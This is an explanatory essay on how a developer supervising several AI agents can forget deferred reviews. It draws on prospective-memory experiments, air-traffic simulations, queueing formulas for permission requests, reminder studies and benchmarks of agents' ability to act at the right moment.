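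The explanation is plausible but untested, because Loft and colleagues did not compare the same chore with its cue inside and outside the office. They also counted an event chore only if the person did it within 20 seconds of the cue. Someone who found the purple light a minute later failed, even though the delay would not have harmed the washing. The researchers want to see experiments with looser deadlines.

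A supervisor's agents often run in separate windows or tabs, so her situation is more like the house than the puzzle table. If only B's window shows that B has finished, she has to keep going to look, as if B were in another room. A notice where she is working would be closer to the red pen. Separate windows complicate the prediction that she would forget the check on C first. The time is usually visible in the corner of her screen and she knows when C is due, so she may be more likely to check C on time than to discover that B has finished, although B will stay finished until she looks.

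### Several intentions at once

The developer owes three reviews at once, while many experiments give people a single intention. *Loads and loads and loads* (Meier and Zimmermann, 2015) reviews experiments that give people more to look out for, usually by adding cue words for the same action. In one experiment, people who had to respond to any of four words missed them more often than people who had one word. In others, going from one word to six, or from four to eight, did not change how often people missed them. The extra words could still slow people's other work. Cohen and colleagues found no significant slowing with one or two cue words, but with longer lists, people took steadily longer to recognise ordinary words. Meier and Zimmermann add that people with a single cue word see it several times, which may make it easier to catch and so exaggerate the burden of a longer list in some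 of these comparisons.

One set of experiments separated noticing a cue from remembering what to do about it. Students held down the shift key while deciding whether strings of letters were words. Releasing the key signaled that they had noticed a cue, and the next key they pressed showed whether they remembered the action. Some pressed the same key for every cue, while others pressed 1 for the first, 2 for the second and so on. The more complicated instruction and a more demanding ongoing task each made it harder to remember which action to take. Having more kinds of cue slowed the ongoing task, but only when the cues were whole categories rather than particular words. *Mechanisms of Forgetting*, a systematic review from 2026, concludes from this work that remembering an intention can fail at several points, each sensitive to a different kind of load.

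Deferred reviews resemble the harder instruction because each requires something different. Meier and Zimmermann's results suggest that the developer could return to all three and still have forgotten one of the reasons. The comparison is loose, because pressing 1, 2 and 3 in order mainly requires counting. People can also remember more than this experiment might suggest. Participants in Loft and colleagues' clinical test had eight different tasks, some pending at the same time, and afterwards correctly identified 95% of them from multiple-choice lists.

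### Remembering a review that never happened

Koriat and Ben-Zur's interviewees could only guess how often they wrongly believed they had done something. Experimenters can measure this by presenting the same cue twice. Meier and Zimmermann describe experiments in which people pressed one key for a new cue and another if the cue came back and they remembered responding to it. Young adults tended to claim responses they had never made, while older adults more often forgot that they had responded.

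In one experiment, students rated 300 words for pleasantness and watched for animal names, some of which appeared twice. When an animal they had missed appeared again, they said 49% of the time that they had already responded to it and treated it as new 35% of the time. The researchers suspected that the students remembered the word and assumed they had responded to it. When students had responded to an animal the first time, they forgot and responded as if it were new 18% of the time. That figure fell to 6% among students who had to say the animal's name aloud as well as press a key, but they were no less likely to claim responses they had never made.

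Similarly, a supervisor who dimly remembers seeing the notice that B had finished could infer that she read the code. The inference is wrong in the cases that matter, when she saw the notice and did nothing about it.

Saying that one has done something may also strengthen the belief that one did it. *Can false denials turn fact into fiction* (2022) reports an experiment in which 30 people performed some actions and only imagined others. After falsely admitting to an action they had imagined, 16 of them later reported having performed it. Falsely denying an action they had performed had almost no such effect. The experiment did not involve remembering a postponed task, but a developer who tells a colleague "yes, I looked at that", meaning to do it in a minute, is in a similar position.

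### How laboratory tasks differ from reviews

Meier (2019), in *Toward an Ecological Approach to Prospective Memory*, recalls that the psychologist Ulric Neisser criticised memory research for its distance from everyday life, and that research on prospective memory began with naturalistic studies. The 1990 design gave up some of that realism to gain control. The differences between conditions, such as between an interrupted and an uninterrupted delay, are therefore more useful for understanding agent supervision than the percentages.

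Most of the participants were students. McDaniel and colleagues excluded people with weak working memory from their second experiment because such people had tended to press the key at once instead of waiting. Professional developers might forget less, since they have more practice at handling several tasks and more reason to care about the result. But they may also be older, and the older adults in Loft and colleagues' house experiment completed only 22% of the event chores, compared with 61% for the younger ones.

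The finding that waiting longer does no harm comes from delays of up to 40 seconds, and Einstein and colleagues warn that it may not hold for longer ones. In experiments with delays of 1 to 20 minutes, people missed more nonfocal cues the longer they waited, with most of the loss in the first minutes, but focal cues did not show this decline. A few researchers have tested longer delays. In *Consolidation of Prospective Memory* (2017), participants had to remember 20 pairs of cues and responses for two hours, and some then took a surprise test two days later. B's code may easily wait that long, but most of the evidence concerns much shorter waits.

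The actions in these experiments were trivial. Pressing the slash key takes a moment, and nobody has a reason to avoid it. A developer who remembers B's code may see how long it is and put it off again, and each time she does, she forms a new intention that she could forget. The key press also fits easily into work that already consists of pressing keys. One experiment covered by *Mechanisms of Forgetting* suggests that this helps, because people remembered an intended response much better when it overlapped with the responses they were already making.

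Finally, the cues in these experiments came often. A red screen appeared about every four minutes, and the syllables in Laera and colleagues' study every two. Each cue a person catches reminds her that more may follow. A supervisor who has put off one unusual check gets no such reminders, so the experiments may underestimate how often people forget the rarest reviews.

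## Simulated control rooms and the arithmetic of waiting requests

In a simulated air traffic sector, the deferred task is part of the work around it, unlike the students' task of watching for the syllable "tor" while judging words. The participant watches a map of aircraft entering, crossing and leaving a zone. She accepts each one as it arrives, hands it over to the next controller as it leaves, and keeps any two from coming too close together. Most aircraft need only these routine steps, but she must remember to treat a few of them differently some minutes later. A developer with four agents is in a similar position. Several things change at once whether or not she is looking, most of them need the usual response, and she has to remember which one she meant to handle differently.

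In most of these experiments, a cue on the screen marks the moment to act, such as an aircraft starting to flash, and the typical error is to handle that aircraft in the routine way. The closest equivalent is a developer who answers A promptly but approves the database change she had meant to refuse. Fewer simulator experiments have tested whether people go back to something without a cue on the screen.

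### Routine traffic and missed exceptions

Stone, Dismukes and Remington (2001), in *Prospective Memory in Dynamic Environments*, had 28 students direct dots representing aeroplanes around a ring of numbered points. As each dot neared a point, the student clicked on the dot and then on the next point. Three times in every seven-minute trial, an instruction appeared for ten seconds, telling the student to send a particular aeroplane to an alternative point when it reached a certain point one, three or five minutes later.

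Students missed 7% to 8% of these diversions with three aeroplanes on the screen and 17% to 22% with seven or eight. The figures cover only instructions that the students could still repeat at the end of the trial. Each trial contained three diversions regardless of the number of aeroplanes, so the additional ordinary traffic raised the error rate. By analogy, a developer may become more likely to forget a pending review of one agent when she adds others that need nothing unusual.

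The researchers then had 20 other students do the same task while repeating aloud a magazine article heard through headphones. These students missed 17% to 20% of the diversions with few aeroplanes and 28% to 34% with many, presumably because they could no longer repeat the instructions to themselves. Yet they directed the ordinary aeroplanes about as well as the first group. Similarly, a supervisor who keeps her agents moving during a phone call might think she is coping, even though the call has harmed her memory for the exceptions.

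### Aids that flash when the action is due

Loft, Smith and Bhaskara (2011), in *Prospective memory in an air traffic control simulation*, tested whether an on-screen aid could help people remember to depart from a routine. Participants accepted aircraft, handed them off and looked for conflicts, meaning pairs of aircraft on course to come too close together. For certain target aircraft, they had to replace the routine acceptance with a different action. The aid showed the details of the target aircraft and the action each one needed.

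Participants made fewer errors with targets when the aid flashed at the moment a target needed accepting. Their acceptance of ordinary aircraft and detection of conflicts also suffered less. Aids that gave the details without signalling the moment were no better than no aid. The Association for Psychological Science's *Memory Research Offers Clues to Preventing Human Error* compares such static aids to Post-It notes, which don't help people who forget to look at them.

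An earlier simulation supports this. Vortac, Edwards and Manning (1995), in *Functions of External Cues in Prospective Memory*, varied when a written cue was visible and found that it mainly helped people recall the action at the end of the wait, rather than rehearse it in the meantime. A developer who types "check whether C's plan touches the customer records" into a notes file has a record of what to check, but she still has to remember to open the file in ten minutes.

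Loft, Smith and Roger Remington then varied how often targets appeared. In their first experiment, published in 2013, people dealt with 20 target aircraft over 40 minutes, and flashing aids cut errors by 11%. In the second, a single target appeared about 40 minutes after the instruction, and the aids cut errors by 34%. The larger benefit makes sense if people are more likely to forget an intention they have not had to act on for 40 minutes. Supervisors also go long periods without needing to make their rarest checks.

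An aid right next to the target aircraft helped people accept that aircraft faster, but only an aid placed elsewhere made their other work slow down less. A developer may face the same trade-off. A warning inside A's window should speed up her answer to A, while one in a fixed corner of the screen might leave her freer to work on the bug.

*Reducing prospective memory error and costs in simulated air traffic control* (2016) found that extended practice without aids reduced neither errors nor interference with other work. With aids, practice removed the interference, but some errors remained. People did best in a second experiment, in which they had aids and the instructions did not describe the job as a memory task. They were accurate, and their other work did not suffer. The researchers suggest that people decide in advance how much attention an intention will need, then revise the amount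 once they learn that they can rely on the aid. People would presumably learn not to rely on an unreliable aid.

### Interruptions and longer waits

Two sets of experiments tested whether interruptions do as much harm in the simulator as they did with the red screens. In *Remembering to execute deferred tasks in simulated air traffic control*, Wilson, Farrell and colleagues (2018) gave people two deferred tasks: to hand off a particular aircraft with a different action from the usual one, and to come back to a conflict between two aircraft and resolve it. During the wait, the display sometimes went blank, or people had to do a demanding memory test or take charge of a second air traffic sector.

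The interruptions had no effect on the deferred handoff, but they did affect the deferred conflict. Even a blank screen slowed people down when they returned to the conflict, and the memory test and the second sector slowed them no further. But people who had been running a second sector were more likely than those who had looked at a blank screen to leave the conflict unresolved. From a model of the response times, the researchers concluded that these people had probably forgotten the conflict and were not merely slow to get to it.

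The contrast probably depends on the cue. The aircraft due for handoff flashed, so people had to deal with it anyway and only needed to remember that it was special. Nothing flashed for the conflict, which people had to return to as soon as the interruption ended. Of the interruptions, the second sector did the most damage and most resembled the main task. If the same holds when supervising agents, a developer who interrupts a half-finished review of B's code to take a phone call is more likely to resume it than one who interrupts it to review D's code in a window that looks the same.

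In *Prospective Memory Performance in Simulated Air Traffic Control*, Wilson, Strickland and colleagues (2019) returned to the handoff task to test whether interruptions had left performance unharmed only because people had time to recover afterwards. In each five-minute trial, a message asked the participant to hand off one aircraft with an arrow key instead of the usual H. Trials had a median of 13 routine handoffs, so pressing H was a strong habit. The aircraft flashed 37, 77 or 117 seconds after the message, and on half the trials people spent 27 seconds of the wait controlling another sector. In some cases, they had to act as soon as they returned.

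Among the 70 students in the analysis, the interruption did not affect how often they remembered or how quickly they acted, even when the aircraft flashed immediately afterwards. Yet 70% said the deferred handoff was the task the interruption had made hardest. Longer waits led to more errors, with or without an interruption. This is the reverse of the red-screen experiments, in which interruptions caused harm but longer delays did not.

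The result also differs from that of Stone and colleagues, who found no more errors after five minutes than after one. Wilson and colleagues point out that Stone's students held up to three instructions at once, so each new one may have reminded them of the others. The students also had to recall their instructions after every trial, which probably kept them in mind.

The pending handoff also affected other work. People detected 88% of conflicts when they had no deferred handoff to remember, and 82% when they had one to remember for at least part of the time the two aircraft were in the sector. The longer the overlap, the more conflicts they missed. They did no worse at accepting aircraft, perhaps because a flashing aircraft is easy to notice and accepting it takes no thought. A developer trying to remember a pending review might therefore clear simple notices as fast as usual but do worse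 at debugging.

All these participants were students or other novices with a few hours' training. Wilson and colleagues note that real controllers learn which events recur at which points in their sector, which spares them much of the effort. A developer who has run the same kind of agent for months may benefit similarly, but less so if the agents' tasks keep changing.

### Three reasons an aircraft waits

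Air traffic simulations show whether people remember. Simulations of one person in charge of several uncrewed aircraft also show how long each aircraft waits for attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, started from a formula that earlier researchers had devised for ground robots:

number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ interaction time + 1

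Neglect time is how long a vehicle can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long a person takes to bring it back up. The formula for how many vehicles one person can supervise divides neglect time by interaction time and adds one. If an agent works for 12 minutes before it needs the developer, and she then takes 3 minutes to deal with it, the formula gives 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5 agents, because she can serve one while the other four work.

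This is an ideal, because it assumes that she turns to each agent the moment it needs her. Cummings and Mitchell distinguish three reasons why a vehicle waits:

- **Interaction:** the operator is attending to the vehicle but has not yet understood the problem, found a solution and sent the command.
- **Queue:** the operator is busy with another vehicle.
- **Loss of situation awareness:** the operator does not realise that the vehicle needs her. Situation awareness means perceiving what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next.

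Interaction time already contains the first of these waits, so they add the other two to the formula:

number of vehicles = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + queue waits + waits from lost awareness) + 1

If each request also waits 3 minutes before the developer starts on it, the limit falls from five agents to 12 ÷ 6 + 1 = 3. The formula in effect counts the wait as time spent on that agent, although the developer may be serving another agent during it. Cummings and Mitchell present the result as an upper limit, not a forecast of how many vehicles a person could control.

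The measured waits come from 12 people, most with military or flying experience, who each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking a series of targets. The aircraft flew themselves, but operators had to change plans when something unexpected happened and, in most versions, to arm and fire the weapons. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13.

Waits caused by lost awareness averaged 264 seconds, compared with 82 seconds for interaction and 35 seconds in the queue. Lost awareness accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. Cummings and Mitchell counted a wait as lost awareness only if an aircraft needed attention while the operator was doing nothing else. In a common case, the operator had forgotten to arm and fire at a target and left the aircraft circling. The longest delays therefore happened when the operator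 had time to act but did not know, or had forgotten, that action was needed.

Adding the waits to the formula cut the predicted number of vehicles by 36% to 67%, depending on how the software helped the operator. The smallest cut came with software that armed and fired by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds, so considerable delay remained even when the operator only had to handle exceptions. In another version, the computer highlighted busy periods ahead and recommended schedule changes, but operators became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the aircraft. Only three people used each version, so the comparison between versions is weak. The average wait from lost awareness is also uncertain, since individual waits varied by nearly as much as the average.

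### Sixteen requests an hour

The time requests spend in the queue is the part of the delay that can be predicted mathematically. Suppose that each of the developer's four agents raises four requests an hour and that a request takes her 3 minutes on average. The 16 requests take up 48 minutes of every hour, so she is busy 80% of the time. Requests still have to wait, even though she has 12 minutes to spare, because they bunch together and she can't use quiet periods to work on requests that haven't come yet.

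In the simplest queue model, requests arrive at random, the time each one takes varies widely around the average, and one person deals with them in order of arrival. The average wait before she starts on a request is:

average wait = load ÷ (1 − load) × average handling time = 0.8 ÷ 0.2 × 3 minutes = 12 minutes

The average number of requests waiting is the arrival rate multiplied by the average wait: 16 an hour × 0.2 hours = 3.2. One request in five gets immediate attention, and about one in nine waits more than half an hour.

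The wait rises much faster than the load. With two agents she would be busy 40% of the time, and a request would wait 2 minutes. A third agent raises the wait to 4.5 minutes, and a fourth raises it to 12. A fifth brings the load to 100%, and the formula has no answer because the average wait keeps growing for as long as she works.

*A Queuing Theory Approach to Pilot-Controller Coordination for m:N Operations* (Saephan and Sadler, 2025), a NASA study, applies the same model to one pilot making radio calls for several air taxis. Saephan and Sadler took the length of a call, about 14 seconds, from recordings of pilots in a simulator, and simulated when the calls would fall due. With eight aircraft, the pilot was busy 55% of the time and a call waited 17 seconds. With 12, the pilot was busy 80% of the time and a call waited 56 seconds, about four times the length of a call, as in the developer's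 case. This match isn't independent confirmation, because they calculated the waits from the same formulas. They also assumed that the pilot loses no time switching between calls, whereas a person who has to recall what an agent was doing certainly loses time. Saephan and Sadler, like Cummings and Mitchell, cite earlier research in which operators performed worse once they were busy more than 70% of the time.

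Agent requests probably vary in length more than radio calls do. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) models people who check AI output with a more general formula, which multiplies the wait by (1 + variability) ÷ 2. Variability is the variance of the handling time divided by the square of its average. In the simplest model it equals 1, so the factor has no effect. If every request took exactly 3 minutes, variability would be 0 and the average wait in the developer's queue would halve to 6 minutes. If nine requests in ten were quick approvals taking 1 minute and the tenth was a piece of code taking 21, the average handling time would still be 3 minutes and she would still be busy 80% of the time. But variability would be 4, and the average wait would be 30 minutes.

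Bartolucci and Vivo also work out how a reviewer should respond to a long queue. Time spent on one draft delays all the others, so a reviewer who wants to limit total losses from delays and errors passes more of the lower-risk drafts unchecked and spends less time on the rest. Errors that get through create repair work later, which lengthens the queue again. This result comes from a mathematical model of a reasonable reviewer, not from observing real ones, but it gives another reason why a review may be missing even though nobody forgot it.

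How much a wait matters depends on what the agent does in the meantime. *SARC* (2026), a proposal for building oversight rules into agent systems, compares the expected wait with how long the action can still be easily undone. If the wait is longer, the request reaches a person too late to be useful. A 12-minute average wait would be harmless for B's code but too long for C's plan. The rule for when an agent must ask also determines the arrival rate, so *SARC* treats the rule and the number of reviewers as a single decision.

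### When blocked agents stop asking

A queue of permission requests can't realistically grow forever. The *Queuing Theory Cookbook* lists an unlimited population of customers among the simple model's assumptions, which means that future arrivals do not depend on past ones. Here there are only four agents, and an agent that has stopped to ask, as A did about the database, raises no further requests until the developer answers. At most four requests can therefore be outstanding.

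The table compares the two cases. In both, an agent works for an average of 12 minutes between requests, and a request takes an average of 3 minutes. In the first case, each agent raises four requests an hour, whether or not its earlier requests have been answered. In the second, each agent stops until it gets an answer.

| Agents | Requests keep coming: time busy | Average wait | Agents stop until answered: time busy | Average wait | Agents at work, on average |
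|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 4.5 min | 55% | 1.4 min | 2.2 |
| 4 | 80% | 12 min | 69% | 2.4 min | 2.8 |
| 5 | 100% | Grows without limit | 80% | 3.7 min | 3.2 |
| 8 | Over 100% | Grows without limit | 97% | 9.8 min | 3.9 |

When agents stop to wait for a response, the waits stay moderate but agents sit idle. Going from four agents to eight doubles the number of windows but adds only about one working agent, and leaves the developer almost no time for her own bug.

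The second case fits A, which cannot continue without permission, but not B if B can start another task as soon as it finishes the last one. Unread code can then pile up without limit while every agent looks busy. A developer with both kinds of item can therefore tell from idle agents that permission requests are waiting, but has no such sign for unread code.

### Newest first

The figures so far assume that the developer takes requests in the order they arrived. A list of notices with the latest at the top encourages her to take the newest first, and an old request can then wait indefinitely even if she never stops working.

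Suppose agent B reports at 10:00 that it has finished, while the supervisor is handling another request. She completes that request at 10:03, just as a new one appears at the top of the list. She takes the new one and finishes it at 10:06, when another appears. If this continues all day, B's report is never reviewed, even though it is the only item waiting.

Requests do not arrive so regularly, and at 80% load she would eventually clear the list and reach B. In the simplest model, newest-first handling does not change the average wait, which stays at 12 minutes. It makes many waits very short and a few very long, so the average hides the old items. Six agents each raising four requests an hour would push the load above 100%, producing 24 requests an hour when she can handle 20. She would never reach about one in six if she took the newest first, whereas if she took them in order she would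 reach them all eventually, though later and later.

An old request can go unanswered even if agents stop working until the supervisor responds. For example, three agents that each work for six minutes and then need three minutes of her time will keep her continuously busy if their requests are evenly spaced. A fourth agent's older request then stays at the bottom of the list.

### Where forgetting would enter the formulas

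Taking the newest first is a bad rule, but the developer in that example still has B on her list and would get to it if the others went quiet. Queue formulas assume that every request stays in the queue until someone deals with it, and that a free person always knows what is waiting. They have no term for a request that someone saw, put off and forgot.

Leaving out forgotten requests can make the figures look better than they should. Suppose the developer forgets one request in ten as soon as she puts it aside, and nothing reminds her of it. She now handles 14.4 requests an hour instead of 16. Her load falls from 80% to 72%, and the average wait for the requests she does answer falls from 12 minutes to just under 8. Anyone watching her response times would think she had improved, even though about 13 requests go unanswered in an eight-hour day.

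The simulator experiments suggest that the share of requests she forgets would rise with load instead of staying at one in ten. Stone and colleagues' students missed more diversions when there was more traffic, and the students in Wilson and colleagues' 2019 experiment missed more handoffs after longer waits. Extra agents bring both more traffic and longer waits, but the queue models described here do not include the resulting increase in forgetting.

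Cummings and Mitchell's formula comes closest, because its waits from lost awareness include aircraft that the operator forgot. It still does not predict forgetting, since someone has to measure those waits and enter them. The measurement also combines operators who never noticed that an aircraft needed them with operators who noticed and then forgot. The formula also requires waits that end, so it can count the four minutes an aircraft was left circling but not the wait for code that nobody ever reads.

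## Experiments on reminders and on AI agents that give them

A request that the developer saw, put off and forgot stays unanswered until something reminds her of it. She can set herself a reminder, ordinary software can send one, or an AI agent can offer to remind her. Psychologists have tested what makes reminders work for people. In 2026 computer scientists began testing whether AI agents can remember to act at the right moment, which an agent must do to remind someone.

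### Naming both the cue and the action

An intention such as "when B finishes, read its database code" has two parts, a cue and an action. Guynn, McDaniel and Einstein (1998), in *Prospective memory*, tested which of the two a reminder has to mention.

In their first two experiments, 64 US Air Force recruits learned three words, such as "anatomy", and then worked through 100 word puzzles, circling any of the three words that turned up as an answer. After every 25 puzzles, half of the recruits saw a message telling them to remember the three words. The messages made no reliable difference. Recruits who saw them circled 60% of the learned words they found in one experiment and 57% in the other, compared with 59% and 66% for those who did not.

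In the next two experiments, 179 students got either no reminder or a reminder of the words, of what to do on finding them, or of both. Peper, Alakbarova and Ball (2022), in *Benefits From Prospective Memory Offloading Depend on Memory Load and Reminder Type*, repeated the comparison with 171 students, who had to type a particular word when they saw another, such as "elbow" after "candle". The reminders in this study stayed at the top of the screen throughout. The table shows how often people acted on the cues.

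| Reminder | Guynn and colleagues: circle the word | Guynn and colleagues: press a key | Peper and colleagues: type the paired word |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 31% | 30% |
| Cue only | 28% | 36% | 24% |
| Action only | Not tested | 56% | 46% |
| Cue and action | 95% | 82% | 67% |

Mentioning only the cue did not help in any of the three experiments. In the key-pressing experiment, students who got cue-only reminders pressed the key for only 36% of the words. They did not connect the words with the key, although every one of them could name all three words at the end.

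Mentioning only the action may have helped because people thought of the cue themselves. Of the 25 students reminded only of the key, 20 said they had also thought of the words. Those 20 responded to 67% of the cues, and the other five responded to 14%. In the later experiment, the gain from action-only reminders was too small to be statistically reliable. *Outsourcing Memory to External Tools*, a review by Gilbert, Boldt and colleagues (2022), cites a study in which cue reminders worked better than action reminders. Whether the cue or the action matters more is therefore unsettled, but a reminder can include both.

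The reminder "When B finishes, check whether its code deletes customer records" includes when to act, what to do, and the doubt that made the developer want to look, while "You have three pending items" includes none of these.

### Longer lists and constant reminders

In the other three experiments by Peper and colleagues, reminders helped more when people had more to remember. In one, students had to press a key whenever they saw a particular word, or any of four words. Without a reminder, they responded 86% of the time with one word and 55% with four. With the words listed at the top of the screen, they responded 97% and 83% of the time. When students had to respond to whole categories, such as any bird or any vegetable, a reminder did little for those with one category but raised responses from 11% to 47% for those with four. The reminders did not reliably slow the students' other work.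 A list of pending reviews might therefore help a developer little with one agent but a lot with four.

These lists worked even though they named only the cues. Every cue called for the same key press, so students had little else to remember. The students in the 1998 key-pressing experiment also had a single key to press, but their reminders disappeared about a minute before each cue. Peper and colleagues suggest that people checked the permanent category list to see whether a word was a cue, instead of searching their memories. A supervisor who looks at a dashboard of waiting agents could likewise avoid relying on memory.

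A supervisor may stop looking at a reminder that never goes away. Guynn and colleagues raise the possibility that people get used to such reminders, and Peper and colleagues cite as evidence the air traffic simulation in which only flashing aids helped. The permanent lists in the later experiments worked for about 200 short trials, but those experiments don't show whether people would still check the lists at the end of a working day.

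### Too many reminders, or a bad moment

Repeating an unhelpful reminder did not make it helpful for the recruits, and adding to a good one did not help the students. Students told to remember the words and the action responded to 95% of the cues. Those also told to imagine themselves carrying out the action responded to 76%, although the difference was borderline.

A reminder that came six minutes before the cue worked about as well as one that came one minute before it, so a reminder about B's code could arrive a few minutes early.

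Every reminder in these experiments was about a task that was still pending, so the experiments did not test how someone responds to a useful reminder after dismissing forty useless ones. A weaker response seems likely.

The risk of a badly timed reminder is easier to estimate. If the timer for C rings during a phone call, the developer has to remember C until the call ends. She is in much the same position as the students who saw a red screen and had to wait before pressing a key, some of whom forgot within 40 seconds. A "remind me again in ten minutes" button would protect her better than silencing the alarm, because it sets a new timer and leaves her nothing to remember.

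### When a reminder is worth setting

Most experiments on reminders give them to participants. Gilbert and colleagues review research on intention offloading, which is storing an intention in an external record or reminder, and focus on when people choose to do it.

In the basic task, people drag ten numbered circles to the bottom of a box in order. Before they start, they get an instruction such as "drag number 3 to the top instead". They can remember it or immediately move circle 3 next to the top edge, so that its position reminds them when they reach it. The researchers compare this to putting something by the front door so you don't leave without it. People set reminders more often when they had three instructions to remember instead of one, and when arithmetic questions interrupted them, which were also the conditions in which they did worse from memory alone.

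A later version measures whether people set reminders too often. They earn 10 points for each instruction they carry out from memory, or a smaller number, which varies, if they use reminders. A reminder pays when:

points with a reminder × accuracy with a reminder > 10 × accuracy from memory

Someone who remembers 55% of instructions worth 10 points each earns an average of 5.5 points per instruction. If reminders make her perfect, she should refuse them when each reminded instruction is worth 5 points and accept them when it is worth 6. In *Microstructural organization of superior longitudinal fasciculus and cingulum bundle*, people averaged 60% from memory and 96% with reminders, so the break-even value was about 6.3 points.

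People consistently choose reminders more often than this calculation recommends, and a person's tendency to do so is stable over time. Part of the reason is that people tend to underestimate how much they will remember. In one experiment that Gilbert and colleagues describe, people with less confidence in their memories set more reminders, even though their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy.

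The circles task involves waits of seconds, and Peper and colleagues object that people can keep the instruction in mind for that long. Gilbert and colleagues reply that the task predicts behaviour over longer periods. Participants could earn small bonuses by opening a web link after two, five and seven days. Those who did better on the circles task remembered the link somewhat more often, and their performance on it predicted this better than standard prospective memory tests did.

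For agent reviews, the trade-off is in time instead of points. Suppose that setting a timer for C takes 10 seconds and forgetting C causes 30 minutes of repair work. The timer saves time on average if it lowers the chance of forgetting by more than 10 ÷ 1,800, or about 0.6 percentage points. If she also needs two minutes to get back to her bug after the alarm, the timer has to lower the chance by more than 130 ÷ 1,800, or about 7 percentage points, which is still easy to justify. But if forgetting the review would cause only five minutes of repair work, the timer has to lower the chance by about 43 percentage points.

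These numbers are invented, but they show why a preference for too many reminders would do C little harm but could burden her a lot if she set one for every minor notice. *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading* makes the same point about reminders in general. They can cut errors tenfold or more in experiments, but the small burden of each one adds up.

### When an expected reminder does not come

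Someone who relies on a reminder may be worse off if it fails. Peper and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Kelly and Risko for this risk. In their own experiments, reminders did not make people forget what the cues were. Students recognised 98% to 100% of the cues at the end, whether or not a reminder had been on the screen.

Recognising a cue when asked is easier than acting on it unprompted, however, and the experimenters never removed a reminder partway through. Guynn and colleagues describe research by Goschke and Kuhl suggesting that some people keep an intention active in mind only if they do not expect an outside prompt. These people did as well as others when a prompt came, but would presumably have less to rely on if it did not. A developer who expects a chime from B might be able to tell a colleague exactly what she means to check in B's code, yet not think of it all afternoon because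 the chime was off.

### A simulated week for AI agents

An agent that offers to remind someone has to remember the offer while it does other work. Language models can have trouble with this even within a single reply. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) tested three models on more than 8,000 prompts that combined a formatting instruction with a task such as answering trivia or solving a math problem. The models followed the instructions 2% to 21% less often when they also had a task to solve. The drop was largest for instructions about how to end the reply, which suggests that models may also forget requests like "when you finish, tell me to check the database change".

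Models can recall an instruction from a long text and still fail to act on it. In *TriggerBench* (2026), models could retrieve facts almost perfectly from 100,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of one), but they became much worse at stepping in without being asked as the text grew longer.

*PM-Bench*, published by Genglin Liu and Saadia Gabriel in July 2026, tests this over a simulated week of 80 steps. It adapts Virtual Week, a board game that psychologists use to study how people remember errands. At each step, the agent reads a short description of an event, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ways to continue its day. It must also pick the tasks that are due now from a menu that includes tasks due later and lures that are never due.

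At breakfast, for example, the menu might include taking an antibiotic, finishing an intake form and picking up a grocery bag. Only the antibiotic is due. The form can't be finished until an appointment portal posts it, and the agent sees the portal only if it checks. The week has 11 such hidden sources, including the clock and an email inbox. Eleven updates also cancel, replace or reschedule tasks, so an agent that remembers only the original instructions will get those tasks wrong.

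The score, known as F1, penalises both missed tasks and wrong ones:

score = 2 × correct ÷ (2 × correct + wrong + missed)

If three tasks are due and the agent does one of them plus something that isn't due, it has one correct, one wrong and two missed, so it scores 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. An agent that does every available task would miss nothing but would still score badly, as would one that almost never acts.

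### Ledgers, heartbeats and subagents

Liu and Gabriel tested eight models in eight setups. A heartbeat is a periodic message that suggests hidden sources worth checking, without describing their contents. The counts of wrong actions in the table are totals for all eight models.

| Setup | How it works | Average score | Wrong actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | One model with no help | 60.0% | 199 |
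| To-do ledger | The model keeps a list of up to five intentions and rewrites it at every step | 62.8% | 134 |
| Optional heartbeat | The model can switch on a heartbeat every 30 or 60 simulated minutes | 65.1% | 178 |
| Automatic heartbeat, 30 minutes | The heartbeat is always on | 57.8% | 489 |
| Automatic heartbeat, 60 minutes | The heartbeat is always on | 56.6% | 422 |
| Coordinator | Three subagents suggest what to check and do, and a coordinator decides | 45.2% | 273 |
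| Majority vote | The system does whatever more than half of the subagents suggest | 37.2% | 655 |
| Unanimous vote | The system does only what all the subagents suggest | 35.3% | 279 |

The two voting setups reuse the information that the coordinator's subagents had gathered and change only how the system picks its actions. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model, scored 79.1%. The paper's abstract gives it the top score of 65.1%, but that figure is the average for all eight models with the optional heartbeat.

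| Model | Baseline | Ledger | Optional heartbeat | Automatic, 30 min | Automatic, 60 min | Coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.5% | 73.5% | 79.1% | 74.1% | 63.8% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 78.9% | 74.8% | 76.6% | 71.0% | 74.8% | 55.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.4% | 72.5% | 68.1% | 63.4% | 60.7% | 50.9% |
| Mistral Large | 75.3% | 66.7% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 69.3% | 58.1% |
| Mistral Small | 52.6% | 63.4% | 53.0% | 51.6% | 52.7% | 33.6% |
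| Qwen3-32B | 51.4% | 51.7% | 48.5% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 37.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 43.1% | 52.3% | 50.0% | 30.3% | 34.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.0% | 47.8% | 71.9% | 39.8% | 42.5% | 25.7% |

No setup was best for every model, and two models did best with no help. The optional heartbeat's lead depends on Qwen3-8B, whose score rose by 30 points. Without that model, the ledger would come first, 65.0% to 64.1%. Each combination ran once on the same simulated week, so small differences mean little. Newer models have appeared since, so the table is better evidence about the setups than about what the best agents can now do.

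The automatic heartbeats made agents check more often, but also made them act wrongly more than twice as often. With a 30-minute heartbeat, agents did 60% of the tasks that required checking the clock, but only 16% of those that depended on another hidden source. The coordinator's team looked up hidden information 1,661 times across the eight models, compared with 106 for the baseline, yet it did only 5% of the tasks that depended on sources other than the clock. The extra lookups did not ensure that the team checked the right source at the right time or knew how to use what it found.

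Some of the agents' failures resemble the developer's. In one run, GPT-5.4 did the due task in front of it but dropped another it had received on an earlier day. In another, news about a library hold made a task due, but the agent never looked at the source that contained the news. An agent meant to tell the developer when B finishes would fail the same way if B's status appeared only in B's window.

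### Keeping the intention outside the model

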